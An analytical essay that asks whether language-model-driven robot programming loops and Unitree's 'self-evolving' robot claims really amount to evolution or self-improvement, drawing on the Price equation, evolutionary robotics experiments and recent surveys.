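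Robot programs can evolve even though a language model's edits are not random mutations and people decide which programs count as successful. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argues that evolution can work on variation that already leans towards useful changes, and that biology has no theoretical need to separate natural from artificial selection. But he considers culling without reproduction only part of the process. A loop that writes 16 programs and keeps the best one has only culled them. The programs evolve only if the loop bases new versions on the one it kept.

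The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, separates the effect of selection from the changes between parent and offspring. Let $z_i$ be the true success rate of program $i$, $w_i$ the number of new versions that descend from it, and $\Delta z_i$ the average difference between those versions and their parent. The average success rate then changes from one generation to the next by

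$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term is selection, and the second is the effect of the edits. Suppose four programs succeed 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% of the time, and an agent bases all four new versions on the best one. The original four average 40% and the best succeeds 60% of the time, so selection adds 20 points. If the edits add 5 points on average, the new generation averages 65%.

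### Robots that evolved in a computer

In evolutionary robotics, "evolution" had this technical meaning long before language models wrote robot code. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, started with 200 simulated machines with no parts. Random mutations added, removed or changed bars, motors and artificial neurons. A machine's fitness was the distance its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural controller, and fitter machines were more likely to become parents. Usually, nothing moved for several tens of generations. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations and tested about 100,000 machines.

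One Eureka search, by comparison, tries 80 reward functions. The tasks are different, and testing each Eureka candidate requires training a whole policy, but the gap gives some idea of how much a language model's prior knowledge can reduce the amount of searching needed.

Lipson and Pollack then 3D-printed three of the evolved machines. The table gives the distance each travelled, with the physical distances adjusted for the printed robots' smaller size.

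| Machine | In simulation (cm) | In reality (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

All three machines moved in the way the simulation predicted, but the one that did worst in simulation went furthest in reality. The limbs of the other two slipped on the real surface. Lipson and Pollack concluded that evolution would eventually have to use feedback from the physical machines, which this experiment didn't use.

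People snapped the motors into place and specified in the simulator what the printer could make. According to HPCwire (2000), they also set the computer's goal, which was locomotion. Pollack still described the robots as "autonomously designed and manufactured". In the same report, Yoseph Bar-Cohen, who directed a robotics laboratory at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, imagined sending building blocks into space and letting them "evolve themselves", 26 years before Wang used almost the same words.

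Lipson and Pollack argued that artificial creatures could sustain their own evolution only once their design and manufacture were fully automatic. Unitree is far from this. China Daily reports that the company uses robots in its own factories for simple testing tasks, but the robots don't design or build their successors.

### A robot that found its own damage

Six years later, Lipson worked with Josh Bongard and Victor Zykov on a four-legged robot that had no fixed description of its own body. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models of how its parts might fit together. It then chose the next movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because the result would rule out more of them. After 16 movements, it used the best model to work out a way to walk.

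The researchers then removed part of one leg. The robot revised its model, inferred that the leg was shorter, and found a new gait. Its estimate of the damaged leg's length was wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for two versions that chose their movements at random. Before the damage, it had correctly identified how its limbs were arranged in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the random versions, though luck could explain part of that difference.

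The word "self" fits this robot better than "evolution" does. The robot experimented on its own body and used the result to repair its own behaviour, but its body had no descendants. People still chose walking as the goal. The trade magazine The Engineer went further with the headline *The conscious robot*, although its article describes a machine that detects its own shape.

### Which of today's loops evolve?

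The table applies Lewontin's conditions to five current systems. The verdicts are the author's own.

| System | What varies | What leaves descendants | Does it evolve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward code | The best version in each round | Yes |
| RHO | Whole codebases | Several versions, some good at only a few tasks | Yes |
| ENPIRE | Training code on separate branches | Changes that other agents copy | Yes, much as ideas spread between people |
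| SimplEvo | One set of notes | Every revision | No, because no versions compete |
| PEAR | Attempts by one model | No single attempt | Only on a looser definition |

PEAR is the hardest case because training makes successful attempts more common, which looks like selection, but each new attempt comes from the whole network and has no particular parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to drop reproduction from the conditions and require only differences in fitness and inheritance across the population. PEAR might meet that version, but so would much ordinary reinforcement learning.

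In the three systems that clearly qualify, the code evolves. The robot, real or simulated, is the environment in which versions of the code are tested against each other.

Selection also matters much more in some loops than in others. SimplEvo kept every revision of its notes, so the selection term in the Price equation was zero, and the 35-percentage-point rise in its success rate came entirely from the edits. In *Scale and Selection*, by contrast, the practice score ended higher only when a new version had to beat the old one.

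Better language models may make selection less important. ASPIRE's evolutionary search helped Claude Opus 4.6 a great deal but added little for the newest models, partly because those models left few failures to repair. Still, if a model's first program usually works, what the model already knew explains the success. Godfrey-Smith argues more generally that selection may explain less when variation is directed. So as the models improve, these loops may resemble biological evolution less.

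*Position* (2026) argues for "agentic evolution" in language models. It criticises fixed update rules and calls for updates that are "adaptive and goal-directed", so "evolution" here means something close to deliberate development. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) opens with a saying about adaptable species under Charles Darwin's name, but a footnote explains that it doesn't appear in his writings.

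A loop can also have parents, offspring and a winner in every round without selecting anything useful. *The Resolution Hypothesis* reports that, in tests of seven "evolution" methods for software agents with six language models, selection was no better than chance at telling helpful changes from harmful ones. If winners are effectively chosen at random, the selection term averages zero, and biologists call the resulting change drift.

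### Three test cases for "self"

Almost any system can pass or fail a test of "self" depending on how strictly the word is defined, so it helps to try each argument on familiar cases. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but it doesn't learn from doing so. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy improves, but people fix the tasks, reward and learning algorithm in advance. An apprentice carpenter improves with a teacher's help. A sensible definition of "self-improving" should exclude the thermostat and include the apprentice. Reinforcement learning is the disputed case. These comparisons and the conclusions drawn from them are the author's own.

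### Do people do too much of the work?

People choose the robot's goal, build its body and often write its success check. *Agentic Evolution*, which analyses nearly 100 studies, treats this as a basic division between systems. Automatic improvement works best when there is an exact check that is independent of the system. Without one, a system that relies on its own feedback improves less and less and can get worse, and reliable progress depends on human judgement. Unitree's plan fits this description because people still do part of the scoring.

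If dependence on other people's goals and judgements ruled out "self", it would exclude both a thermostat, which works towards a temperature that someone set, and an apprentice carpenter, who makes a door that a customer ordered and whose teacher decides whether it hangs straight. Jiang's autonomy condition would also exclude the apprentice, because it bars corrections during learning. A carpenter who learned from a book and a spirit level could pass, since Jiang allows material that people prepared beforehand. The condition is useful for sorting experiments, because a correction brings in skill from outside, but it is too strict as a general meaning of "self".

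The apprentice's dependence on a teacher also answers part of the objection. People rely on inherited language, tools and methods, and we still say they learn. Outside help therefore doesn't rule out learning, but it isn't evidence of learning either, since the thermostat also depends on people.

Gao and colleagues treat self-evolution as a matter of degree that depends on the "locus of autonomy", meaning whether engineers or the agent direct the learning. Their scale runs from "proto-evolution", such as revising a prompt after feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which a system diagnoses and reorganises itself without people. They call full autonomy an aspiration. The scale fits the apprentice, who needs less help each year, but excludes the thermostat.

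Treating self-evolution as a matter of degree can make the term too broad, though. Nguyen and colleagues require an update to come from experience, to last, and to involve some initiative by the system. They wrote these criteria for humanoids, but a thermostat that records when a family comes home and adjusts its schedule arguably meets all three. If "self-evolving" covers both this thermostat and a robot that redesigns its own training, a buyer learns very little from the word unless the seller also states the degree.

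Recent robot systems have moved up the scale by choosing some of their own practice. SimEX generates simulated tasks and the checks for them, and RoboEvo² proposed its own goals in one experiment, but FIND only picks from tasks that people supplied. Choosing tasks is the best argument for "self", because a teacher would normally do it for an apprentice. It can't be a requirement, however, because a new apprentice may choose none of the tasks and still learn. It also divides reinforcement learning, since under Jiang's definition training can count as self-evolving if it adapts its tasks to the learner's success, but not if it uses a fixed list.

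### Does a frozen model learn?

In many of these loops, the ideas come from a language model trained on human writing, and the model's weights never change. Lanham, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, reserves "true learning" for changes to a model's parameters. By that definition, stored memories and skills would only be aids. Annie Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, argues instead that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for example by learning to find useful information or choose the right tool.

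The objection combines two complaints. One is that the knowledge came from people, which is also true of the apprentice. By that standard, a robot that learned to walk from nothing would be more of a self-improver than one that read a manual first, which seems backwards if the second robot then learns more from its own practice.

The complaint about frozen weights identifies a real difference. Practice changes an apprentice's brain, so the skill remains without the notebook, whereas SimplEvo returns to its original success rate without its practice notes. RoboEvo² moved much of what its coding agent discovered into the policy, which then worked well without the agent. But a system can improve without storing the improvement in its weights. Lanham's standard would also count ordinary reinforcement learning as true learning while excluding ASPIRE's reuse of repairs across tasks.

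The useful ideas don't all have to come from the original model, either. *Predict Before You Modify* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that predicts what a proposed change will do before testing it, then uses the real results to improve its predictions. It outperformed HyperAgents, the system it builds on, in four areas, including robot reward design, with average performance up to 46% higher. What it had learned about predicting changes also helped in a new area. That knowledge came from the system's own experiments, even if a pretrained model made them possible.

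### Is the robot only a test bench?

When a coding agent in a data centre writes a program, a robot arm tries it, and the agent reads the results, one could say that the agent is doing the engineering and the arm is its test equipment. Similarly, nobody says that a wind tunnel improves itself when engineers use it to test wings. This argument is the author's, though Jiang's treatment of a separate, fixed model as an outside helper lends it some support.

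The comparison with a wind tunnel is unfair in one respect, because the robot keeps the new program and a wind tunnel doesn't keep the wing. A prototype aircraft is a closer comparison, since it improves after each flight, but only because its engineers give it a better wing. The objection doesn't apply to the apprentice, who makes the mistake, works out the remedy and remembers it.

The natural reply is to draw the system's boundary more widely. Dong and colleagues count the foundation model, harness and body as one agent. Nguyen and colleagues include a humanoid's policy, perception, memory, planning and the state of its body. If the coding agent is inside the boundary, then the system that tried the program also rewrote it. A thermostat still doesn't qualify, because no part of it keeps a change, but ordinary reinforcement learning does once the learning algorithm counts as part of the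 robot. The surveys disagree about whether reinforcement learning should qualify. Jiang reports that Gao and colleagues count learning from rewards in the environment as a form of self-evolution, whereas Jiang excludes fixed loops.

The claim of self-improvement becomes empty if the boundary of the "self" can move too easily. If it includes Unitree's engineers, the whole company improves itself, as any competent manufacturer does. One reasonable rule, again the author's, is to include a part only if the robot system still uses it when given new work. Under this rule, ASPIRE's coding agent belongs inside, because it writes the program for each new task and draws on its earlier repairs. For the seven CaP-X tasks, RHO's language model belongs outside, because it finishes its work before the robot starts, so it acts as an AI developer improving the robot.

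### A name that suits investors

Wang made his remark the day after Unitree's shares began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market, a debut that China Daily said drew "fresh investor attention" to the commercial prospects of robots. A newly listed company has an obvious reason to prefer "self-evolving" to "automated testing". The same complaint comes up about AI in general. The introduction to a 2026 interview in 凤凰网, *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* ("AI giants hit the brakes together, but real RSI is still far away"), describes recursive self-improvement as a fashionable term in start-up fundraising. Qu Ao, the researcher interviewed, calls it a gimmick for now, though he also sees several real lines of research coming together in it.

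A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to exaggerate. A thermostat maker can advertise a "self-regulating" heater to increase sales, and the description can still be accurate. Unitree also didn't invent this language. Bar-Cohen was using it in 2000, and Gao and colleagues put it in a title in 2025.

The better complaint is that the word misleads people about who does the work. TechRadar's account of Unitree's robots, for example, gave human engineers no role. Even China Daily's article opens by saying that the system could let robots "accelerate their own development", then explains that engineers would help judge the results. The article doesn't mention competing versions that leave descendants, so it gives no reason to call the process evolution in the biological sense either. Wang began with a more modest aim, "dramatically improving robot-development efficiency",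 which describes the plan better.
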